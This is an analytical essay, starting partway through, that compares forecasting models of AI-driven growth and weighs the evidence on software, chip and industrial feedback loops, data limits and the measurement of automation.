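| Aghion and colleagues | Absent | Absent | Investment |
| Korinek and Suh | Outside | Outside | Investment |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Absent | Absent | Investment |
| Jones and Tonetti | Investment | Investment | Investment |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI labour | Absent | Absent |
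| Whitfill and Wu | AI labour | Absent | Absent |
| AI Futures Model | AI labour | Outside | Outside |
| Kwa | AI labour | Outside | Outside |
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | AI labour | Absent | Investment |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | AI labour | AI labour, in part | Investment |

The four rows from academic economics fit these columns loosely. Their models include machines in general instead of chips, and where AI does research, it improves technology in general.

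"AI labour" never appears in the last column because no model represents AI systems and robots building chip factories. Even the most detailed models include only an indirect effect, in which AI raises output and some of that output is spent on chips.

The effect of leaving out a loop depends on the loop. Suppose software doubles every month after full automation and can improve by 4 OOMs in total. At a steady pace, it would reach that limit in 13 months and then stop improving. If software instead stood still and the number of chips doubled every year, the same 4 OOMs would take 13 years, but growth could continue afterwards if there were enough energy. A model without the software loop, such as *GATE*, therefore makes the first years after full automation too slow if that loop is strong. Models with a fixed stock of chips can get the first year right and still put the eventual limit far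 too low.

Which omission matters more for predicting superintelligence depends on how far beyond AGI it is. If it takes 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) and software can supply them, chip factories hardly affect the date. If algorithms stop improving after one OOM, as Erdil and Barnett suspect, most of the remaining gains have to come from chips, and superintelligence could take years longer than Davidson's guess of one year.

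Setting the chip supply outside the model can cause errors in either direction. Kwa's curves, which depend mostly on compute, would be too slow if AI greatly expanded chip production, and too fast if chipmakers could not keep up with the supply he assumed.

### What limits chip production now

Computing power is already growing quickly without help from robots. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, which means it doubles every seven months. Part of this growth comes from better chips, and part probably comes from factories that used to make other products.

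Further growth needs new processor factories, along with more high-bandwidth memory, packaging that joins the memory to the processor, and data centres with electricity. Advanced processors also depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Once stocks run out, the scarcest of these inputs limits how fast output can grow. If processor output could double in one year but memory output took two, output of finished AI chips would double every two years.

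Better AI could shorten some of these delays, for example by finding faults in a production line sooner or planning construction so that fewer crews wait for one another. It would have much less effect on local opposition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled because of local pushback in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth \$85 billion. That is small compared with the hundreds of billions that the largest companies spend each year, but the opposition could grow along with the projects.

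### How fast an automated industry could double

If robots could do all physical work, factories could produce the machines and robots for more factories without needing more people. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, expect automating production to have a dramatic effect even if people still do the research.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. He uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, including goods such as steel, power and machinery. If labour is free, these purchases and the existing equipment determine how fast the economy can grow. In an interview with Forethought, Binder argues that the result holds under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation, and that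 scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier.

In a simplified example, an industrial complex worth \$100 billion can make new plant at an initial rate of \$70 billion a year, beyond replacing what wears out. If the new plant adds to production at once, the complex doubles in a year. If a third of the output goes to consumers instead, doubling takes 18 months.

Construction time has an even larger effect. If every new plant takes two years to build, the doubling time in the example rises from one year to two, because the plants opening today were started two years ago, when industry was smaller and could build fewer of them. Chip factories are among the slowest plants to build, so a one-year average for industry would probably be too optimistic for chips unless AI and robots made construction much faster.

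A yearly doubling is also slower than the present growth of AI computing capacity. AI chip production can grow faster than the economy while its share of the economy rises, but eventually it can grow no faster than the industries that supply it, apart from gains in efficiency. Automation would matter most after that point, because it could let those industries double in one or two years instead of the two decades or more it takes at 3 percent growth.

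Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. If that rate continued, annual production would reach a billion in eight years, though Epoch AI cautions that the trend starts from a tiny and unusual base. Output of four-legged robots, at 81,000 a year, doubles every ten months. At that rate, humanoid production would take about 13 years to reach a billion. Industrial robotic arms are a far more mature product, and their output of 570,000 a year doubles only every eight years. These trends reflect the work of human engineers and managers, so they describe the start of an industrial expansion better than its later stages.

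Davidson and MacAskill describe the later stages in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* First AI directs human workers, then machines reproduce without people, and finally factories build things atom by atom. They also discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week. At that speed, industry would grow by 4 OOMs in about three months and reach *GATE*'s heat limit almost immediately. Some living things copy themselves that fast, so physics allows it, but no one has built a machine that can gather its own materials and make a complete copy of itself. Binder's yearly doubling relies on known industrial processes and is much better supported.

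Davidson and MacAskill think the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. This is plausible if robots can do all the work, because two identical factories can make twice as much as one without any new ideas, whereas two copies of an algorithm are no better than one. Industry can therefore keep doubling even if returns to research are low, although it needs better technology to shorten the doubling time.

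### When loops reinforce one another

Feedback loops that are too weak to cause acceleration separately can cause it together. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software raises the amount of software progress made each month by 0.8 percent. Software's growth rate then falls over time, because monthly progress rises by a smaller percentage than the level of software. Suppose the corresponding figure for chips is 0.7 percent, and that a 1 percent improvement in either technology also raises monthly progress in the other by 0.3 percent. If both improve by 1 percent, monthly progress rises by 1.1 percent in software and 1 percent in chips. Their joint growth rate now rises over time.

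Davidson and colleagues derive the general condition for explosive growth with any number of linked research fields. They add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. They also run a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Its equations reach a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent the singularity if tasks are automated fast enough.

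The other sectors need surprisingly little automation, because a small contribution from them can make up the difference if software alone falls short of the threshold. But six years is the time to a point that no real economy can reach, and the result assumes that software research is already fully automated. It is therefore much weaker evidence about dates than about the effect of modest automation in other sectors.

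Loops can also run between companies. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), feedback amplifies itself when each improvement leads to more than one equally large improvement in the next development cycle. If, for example, each advance at one laboratory led to 0.6 of a further advance there and 0.25 at each of two rivals that learned of it, no laboratory would pass this threshold alone, but the three together would, because the total would be 1.1. The paper also finds that once research is very fast, the length of the development cycle limits the pace of improvement. That cycle would be far longer for chips than for software.

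### Whether the feedback is already strong enough

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists estimate how strong the feedback is today. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

$$\text{returns to research} \times \text{gain in research per index point} \times \text{index points per unit of software progress} > 1$$

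The index is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Cunningham and his co-authors set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate from past models that the index rises by 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7), and by 15 points when it grows tenfold. One more index point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least $1/6.5$, or about 15 percent.

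The actual gain seems to be below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain over the same period.

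Even 9 percent is probably too high. The fourfold figure is the staff's own judgement, and it covers only their labour, which is one input to research. If labour makes up a third of research spending, quadrupling labour raises total research effort about 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point.

However, an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. Two surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest that the gain rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The best index score rose by about 8 points in that time, so the same calculation would give roughly 14 percent a point, just below the threshold. The surveys are hard to compare, but they are a reason not to treat 9 percent as the current value.

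The threshold is uncertain too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates of software progress as high as tenfold a year. At that rate, if research inputs still only tripled, returns to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the average gain of 9 percent. But research inputs may be growing faster, which would mean lower returns for the same progress and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

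The calculation covers only the software loop. The paper also describes an economic loop, in which better AI earns more revenue and the revenue pays for chips and data, but leaves measuring it to later work. A rough estimate suggests this loop could matter as much. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year while the index has risen 14 points a year, so revenue has grown about 8 percent per point. If better models caused all of that growth and computing power rose in step with revenue, the loop through training compute would have a strength of about $0.08 \times 6.5$, or 0.5. The software loop, at 9 percent per point, has a strength of about 0.6, so the two together would slightly exceed 1.

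That sum uses high estimates for both loops. Revenue also grows because customers are still adopting existing models, and laboratories pay for most of their chips with investors' money. If better models caused only half the growth in revenue, the total would fall below 1 again. The economic loop is also slow, since new revenue has to be turned into chips and data centres before it improves AI.

Passing the threshold would not guarantee a long acceleration either. Suppose that training an AI involves two processes, each using half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute a thousandfold wouldn't even double overall efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such short-lived accelerations growth spurts and considers them likely, because AI is better at problems with answers that are easy to check. For the same reason, AI might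 get much better at optimising algorithms without improving as much at the work most of the economy needs. That kind of acceleration could fully automate AI research years before AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks.

Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent.

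## Objections to effective compute as the driver of automation

The compute-centric models assume that two AI systems with the same effective compute can do the same tasks, even if one developer used more chips and the other better algorithms. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* makes the more general assumption that AI capabilities rise continuously with training compute and work on algorithms. If this assumption is wrong, dividing the effective compute gap between partial and full automation by the speed at which effective compute grows does not give the time between them.

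### Evidence that compute predicts ability

Scaling laws are the best evidence for the assumption, but they predict a model's errors on text rather than its performance on tasks. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues showed that a simple formula could predict how well a language model guesses the next piece of text from little more than the model's size and the amount of text it trained on. The *Chinchilla* study corrected the formula two years later. With such a formula, a developer may know in advance how far the next model's error will fall without knowing whether the model will be able to close a company's accounts.

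The appendix to *GATE* also cites a 1976 forecast by Hans Moravec, who estimated that the part of the brain that handles sight could do about 1.6 million times as much processing as the computers then used for vision. If computing power doubles every two years, closing that gap takes about 41 years, and computer vision did become impressive by around 2016. The method succeeded here despite ignoring algorithms, but this is one forecast, picked out after it came true. Engineers also needed neural networks and millions of labelled images, which Moravec's calculation did not include.

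Broad capability indices give more recent support. Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks into one index because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Cunningham and his co-authors estimated that the index rises 15 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Twelvefold annual growth in effective compute should therefore add about 16 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI has measured. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers infer software progress from capability scores. The index also leaves out any work that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

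### How fast software improves

Nobody can observe effective compute directly. The developer, at least, can count physical computation, but the software multiplier is whatever improvement the extra computation does not explain. Anson Ho collected estimates of this multiplier in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Two come from teams that included him, one from Scher, and one from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The last column of the table shows how long 4 OOMs would take if the physical compute of the largest training runs grew fivefold a year and AI did not help with research.

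| Estimate | Software gain per year | Range | Years to cross 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 3.4 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 times | 2 to 40 | 3.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 | 2.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, second method | 20 times | 7 to 40 | 2.0 |
| Scher | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 2.0 |
| Ho's overall guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 2.4 |

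The estimates differ so much because data are scarce and the methods are fragile. One method measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the gain would be 244 million-fold. The other method fits a statistical model to many systems. In the 2024 version, Ho assumed that every developer had equally good software at any given date, which is false, and Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. None of the estimates fully covers improvements made after the main training run, because developers publish little about them.

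Faster software progress shortens the crossing only if the gap stays the same size, and it may not. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and software threefold, they add up to 3.5 OOMs over three years. If software really grew tenfold a year, the same three years covered 5.1 OOMs, but the revised estimate doesn't change how much AI improved in that time. Each OOM therefore produced less improvement. A forecaster who had inferred a gap of 4 OOMs from that period should widen it to 5.8, and the crossing would still take 3.4 years. Davidson drew some of his evidence from comparisons that don't depend on recent software progress, such as brain size, so for his model the effect lies somewhere between no change and the times in the table.

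### Gains that depend on the size of the training run

In these models, a better algorithm multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale, so one that doubles it in a small training run also doubles it in a huge one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and ran experiments to try to identify which inventions were responsible.

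The researchers first trained small models, removing one invention at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7 over the older LSTM design, but a model with all the inventions was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Including other researchers' estimates for untested inventions still left the total gain below a factor of 100.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformers' efficiency advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating to a typical large training run of 2023 gives a factor of 352 for the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. A better balance between model size and training data, the *Chinchilla* correction, contributed a factor of 3.7, and all other changes together contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a total gain of about 3,360-fold,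 or 2.1-fold a year. The first two account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with only about a fifth of the gains. They added that this could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more computation. Gundlach and colleagues later found something close to this.

At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the same decade of inventions may have increased efficiency only 20-fold. Between that scale and the training runs of 2023, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the new algorithms' efficiency advantage over the old ones by 2.3. If developers had never trained with more than $10^{16}$ FLOP, software would have improved about 1.3-fold a year instead of 2.1-fold.

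The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends just as much on the choice of baseline. In a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network on each piece of text, algorithmic efficiency improves by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM. The same models are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so their rate of improvement relative to that baseline is zero.

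The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated across several orders of magnitude. They also leave out everything invented since then, including reinforcement learning for reasoning. Ho points out that AI improved considerably in the year before he wrote, without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms cannot explain.

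Software progress may depend on the scale of training runs, but this has little effect on the forecasts' accuracy while runs keep growing, because the measured rate of progress already includes it. A reviewer of Davidson's draft suggested that it could even shorten the transition from partial to full automation, estimating that the model might miss two orders of magnitude of progress at large scales. The forecasts become less reliable when training runs stop growing. In Davidson's toy calculation, the largest run reaches its maximum share of the world's chips partway through the transition. If software progress also slowed at that point, the second half would take longer than he calculated.

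The effect is largest after full automation, if progress then depends on algorithms alone. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the case where algorithms would improve half as fast if training compute stayed constant. This would halve the returns to software research and could easily prevent an explosion. Halving Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 gives 0.6, at which three years' worth of AI progress would take more than five and a half years. But halving their median would probably count much of the effect twice. Davidson and Houlden had already lowered the returns from 3 to 1.7 because researchers with a fixed stock of chips can't look for algorithms that work only on larger hardware.

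A fixed stock of chips also makes it hard to find algorithms that help only large models. Such algorithms look useless in small experiments, so automated researchers with few chips could discard one as important as the transformer. Ho now thinks an intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before studying these results, but he still gives about a 15 percent chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

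### Data and training environments

Effective compute has no term for data, an objection Trent Kannegieter raised to Davidson's model in *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*. He expected the quality of training data to fall as AI-written text filled the web and as authors sued over copyright, and he cited a forecast that developers might run out of high-quality text by 2026. He thought these problems could cause years of delay and leave many sectors effectively immune to automation.

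Progress has continued despite a shortage of good text, mainly because developers found other ways to train models. But later work supports his claim that data matter. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for progress that compute does not explain. Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by combining published model designs with public datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Using both raised efficiency by 57 percent a year, which compounds to a factor of about 15 over six years, compared with 44 if the separate gains were multiplied.

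These were small models tested on fairly easy questions, and Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design is unimportant. Many inventions are meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down, and an experiment with small runs can't show that benefit. Large models may also benefit less from careful data selection, since they have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Most of the improved datasets were selected from the same scrape of the web, so the progress available from better selection is finite.

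If data account for much of measured software progress, compute-centric models already include their contribution as part of software. But the models forecast that contribution incorrectly, because their research equation has only researchers and compute as inputs. A dataset of how surgeons plan operations, for example, requires surgeons, hospitals and permission.

The problem becomes worse if AI has to learn each skill separately. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments, which are simulated workplaces where AI practises tasks such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. If there were 1,000 occupations, and each needed its own environment that took a team six months to build, fifty teams would need ten years and 500 teams would need one. The time from 20 to 100 percent automation would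 then depend on the number of teams rather than on OOMs of compute. It might be shorter still if AI could build the environments itself. Because developers can work on many occupations at once, the last tasks could also be automated closer together in time than a single scale of difficulty would suggest.

Forethought gives the most detailed reply to the data objection, dividing the future into three phases with a different answer for each. In the first phase, which lasts until AI research is automated, a lack of data could cause significant delay. AI systems have plenty of code to learn from but few examples of good research judgement, and skills they learn in one training environment still transfer poorly to others.

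In the second phase, AI improves its own algorithms. Once data are better than anything a human expert can produce, they become harder to improve, because AI has to create better data instead of collecting them. AI also learns today's methods from millions of human-written tutorials and programs, but none will exist for methods that AI has just invented. According to the post, it would be surprising if these handicaps more than doubled the length of an explosion. They lengthen every step, but later steps can still be faster than earlier ones.

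In the third phase, AI learns the rest of the world's jobs. The author expects that by then AI will have found learning algorithms that need no more examples than a person does. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. The author expects AI to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, though companies may refuse to hand over the data that give them an advantage.

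The reply is persuasive about learning algorithms, which transfer well. The transformer came from work on text and now handles images and sound. But the third phase depends on the second. If AI research stalls for lack of data, nobody will have the efficient learning algorithm that is supposed to overcome the shortage of data in other fields. A lack of data therefore lengthens the transition to full automation most clearly in its early part, and could turn three years into many more if no software explosion occurs.

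### New abilities, reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Some advances reduce the compute needed for an existing ability, while others create a new one. *GATE* counts both as more effective compute, although it acknowledges that the difference is crucial. Training a small model on a large model's answers does only the first. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute, which looks like a 30-fold gain in software efficiency. If such gains make up much of the measured progress in software, the transition from partial to full automation will take longer than estimates based on that progress suggest.

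Reinforcement learning can improve a model more in some fields than in others. Developers give the model problems with answers that a computer can check, and reward the reasoning that leads to correct ones. Ho and Berg estimated that the first reasoning models gained as much on mathematics and science tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. The gain need not be as large on work without checkable answers, such as negotiating a contract, so two systems with the same average effective compute could do quite different sets of tasks. The gain also depends on scale, since reasoning training would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2.

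When AI uses more inference compute on a task, its ability depends even less on training compute. The takeoff models allow extra inference to replace some training compute, but which tasks AI can do then depends on how much a customer will pay for each one. This tends to lengthen the end of the transition from partial to full automation, when the hardest tasks need the most inference.

Kannegieter's second objection is that no amount of compute would give the methods of 2020 the abstract reasoning and common sense that many jobs require. He expected AI to remain a tool for people until researchers made one or two major breakthroughs, with pauses in progress while they looked for them. AI agents have since completed about a sixth of the projects in a test of paid freelance work, so he set the limit too low. But he was partly right about the reason, because developers added a new method, reinforcement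 learning for reasoning, as well as enlarging the old models.

One commenter on his review thought AI would help find the missing breakthrough, by reading papers and testing ideas, and that the new design would need far less data and compute. Progress would then jump. A missing ability can therefore lengthen or shorten the interval in ways that a model with a smooth curve doesn't show. AI might stall at 60 percent of tasks for five years, or one discovery might take it from 20 percent to nearly all tasks within months.

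### The limits of very large training runs

Adding chips can't always make a training run larger. A model learns from data in batches, and it must finish updating on one batch before it starts the next. Within a batch, each layer of the network needs the output of the previous layer. If each update takes at least a second, a three-month run has time for fewer than eight million updates, however many chips the developer owns.

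Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated the training run size at which such delays begin to matter in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*. In a three-month run with the technology of the time, chips spend much more time waiting for data once the run exceeds about $10^{28}$ FLOP. Faster connections between machines raise this threshold to about $10^{30}$ FLOP. A run above roughly $10^{31}$ FLOP cannot be completed in three months, even if the developer accepts that most of the chips will be idle most of the time.

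Grok 4's training used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in mid-2025. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs would reach $10^{28}$ FLOP in mid-2027 and $10^{31}$ in late 2031. How much a limit on physical compute would slow the move from partial to full automation depends on how far away full automation is. The 2025 rerun of Davidson's model puts it 5.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute beyond the best systems of late 2024. If runs stopped growing at $10^{28}$ FLOP, physical compute could supply 2.3 of these orders of magnitude. Software would have to supply the other 3, which would take a little over six years at threefold growth a year, or three years at tenfold growth. If runs could grow to $10^{31}$ FLOP, physical compute could supply all 5.3.

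The lower figure is not a hard limit, since a developer whose chips work half as efficiently can buy twice as many. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also describe ways past both limits, such as larger batches and networks with fewer but wider layers, though they warn that these may be difficult. They expect better connections alone to allow runs at most 100 times larger. Latency therefore makes the later part of the crossing longer, and perhaps the period after it. It does not limit how many copies of a finished AI can run, because the copies can work separately.

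### Tasks that do not fit on one line

*GATE* orders all tasks from easy to hard, so the same increase in effective compute always brings the next task within reach. It acknowledges that physical work may follow different rules. AI has made slower progress on physical tasks, real-world data are expensive, and nobody has good measurements of what these tasks are worth or of how robots turn computation into labour. A delay in robotics directly lengthens the time from partial to full automation in *GATE*, but has little effect on the automation of Davidson's cognitive tasks. "Full automation" in his sense could therefore arrive while people still do most of the building and nursing.

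Uneven abilities cause a similar difficulty within cognitive work. Forethought expects the first AI that matches human researchers to be far faster and better informed than they are, but worse at learning from a few examples. AI's strongest skills bring the 20 percent mark closer and its weakest ones delay full automation, so the interval between the two grows.

Whether AI has automated 100 percent of tasks depends on whether the measure includes new ones. *GATE* uses a fixed set of tasks, and Davidson weights tasks by their value in 2020. Suppose AI can eventually do everything on the 2020 list, but 15 percent of working time goes to newer tasks that AI cannot do. Davidson's measure would show full automation, while a measure based on the work people and machines do at that time would show 85 percent. New work has kept people employed after machines took over their old tasks, and it could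 postpone full automation of the economy for a long time unless AI learns the new tasks as quickly as people do.

### Measuring the automated share

There is no accepted way to measure the share of tasks that AI could readily automate. Figures for 2026 range from under 1 percent to 74 percent, depending on whether they are based on revenue, freelance projects or tests of office work. Better benchmarks would not settle the matter, because part of the difficulty is defining the share. Employers pay for whole jobs, so someone has to decide how much of an accountant's salary pays for answering emails. People can only guess whether a company could rebuild its workflow within a year until one tries. Jobs also change once AI takes over part of them.

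The assumption that effective compute drives automation is hard to test, because effective compute includes an estimated software multiplier and the share of tasks automated, with which it would be compared, is a matter of judgement. If AI automates less than a model predicted, the model's user can make it fit again by raising the training requirement, widening the gap between the requirements for partial and full automation, or lowering the estimate of software progress. Researchers could run a fairer test by choosing a large sample of real work in advance, setting a price for each task, and giving the sample to every new system at a stated cost. Developers would also have to publish how much compute they used for training.

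Until someone does this, the starting point of the three-year forecast also remains uncertain. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, each OOM of effective compute automates about 20 percent of tasks. If people believed that AI could readily automate 20 percent of tasks when the true figure was 40, they would be one OOM further along than they thought. At the recent growth rate of 12-fold a year, one OOM takes about eleven months, nearly a third of the time Davidson expects the full transition to take.
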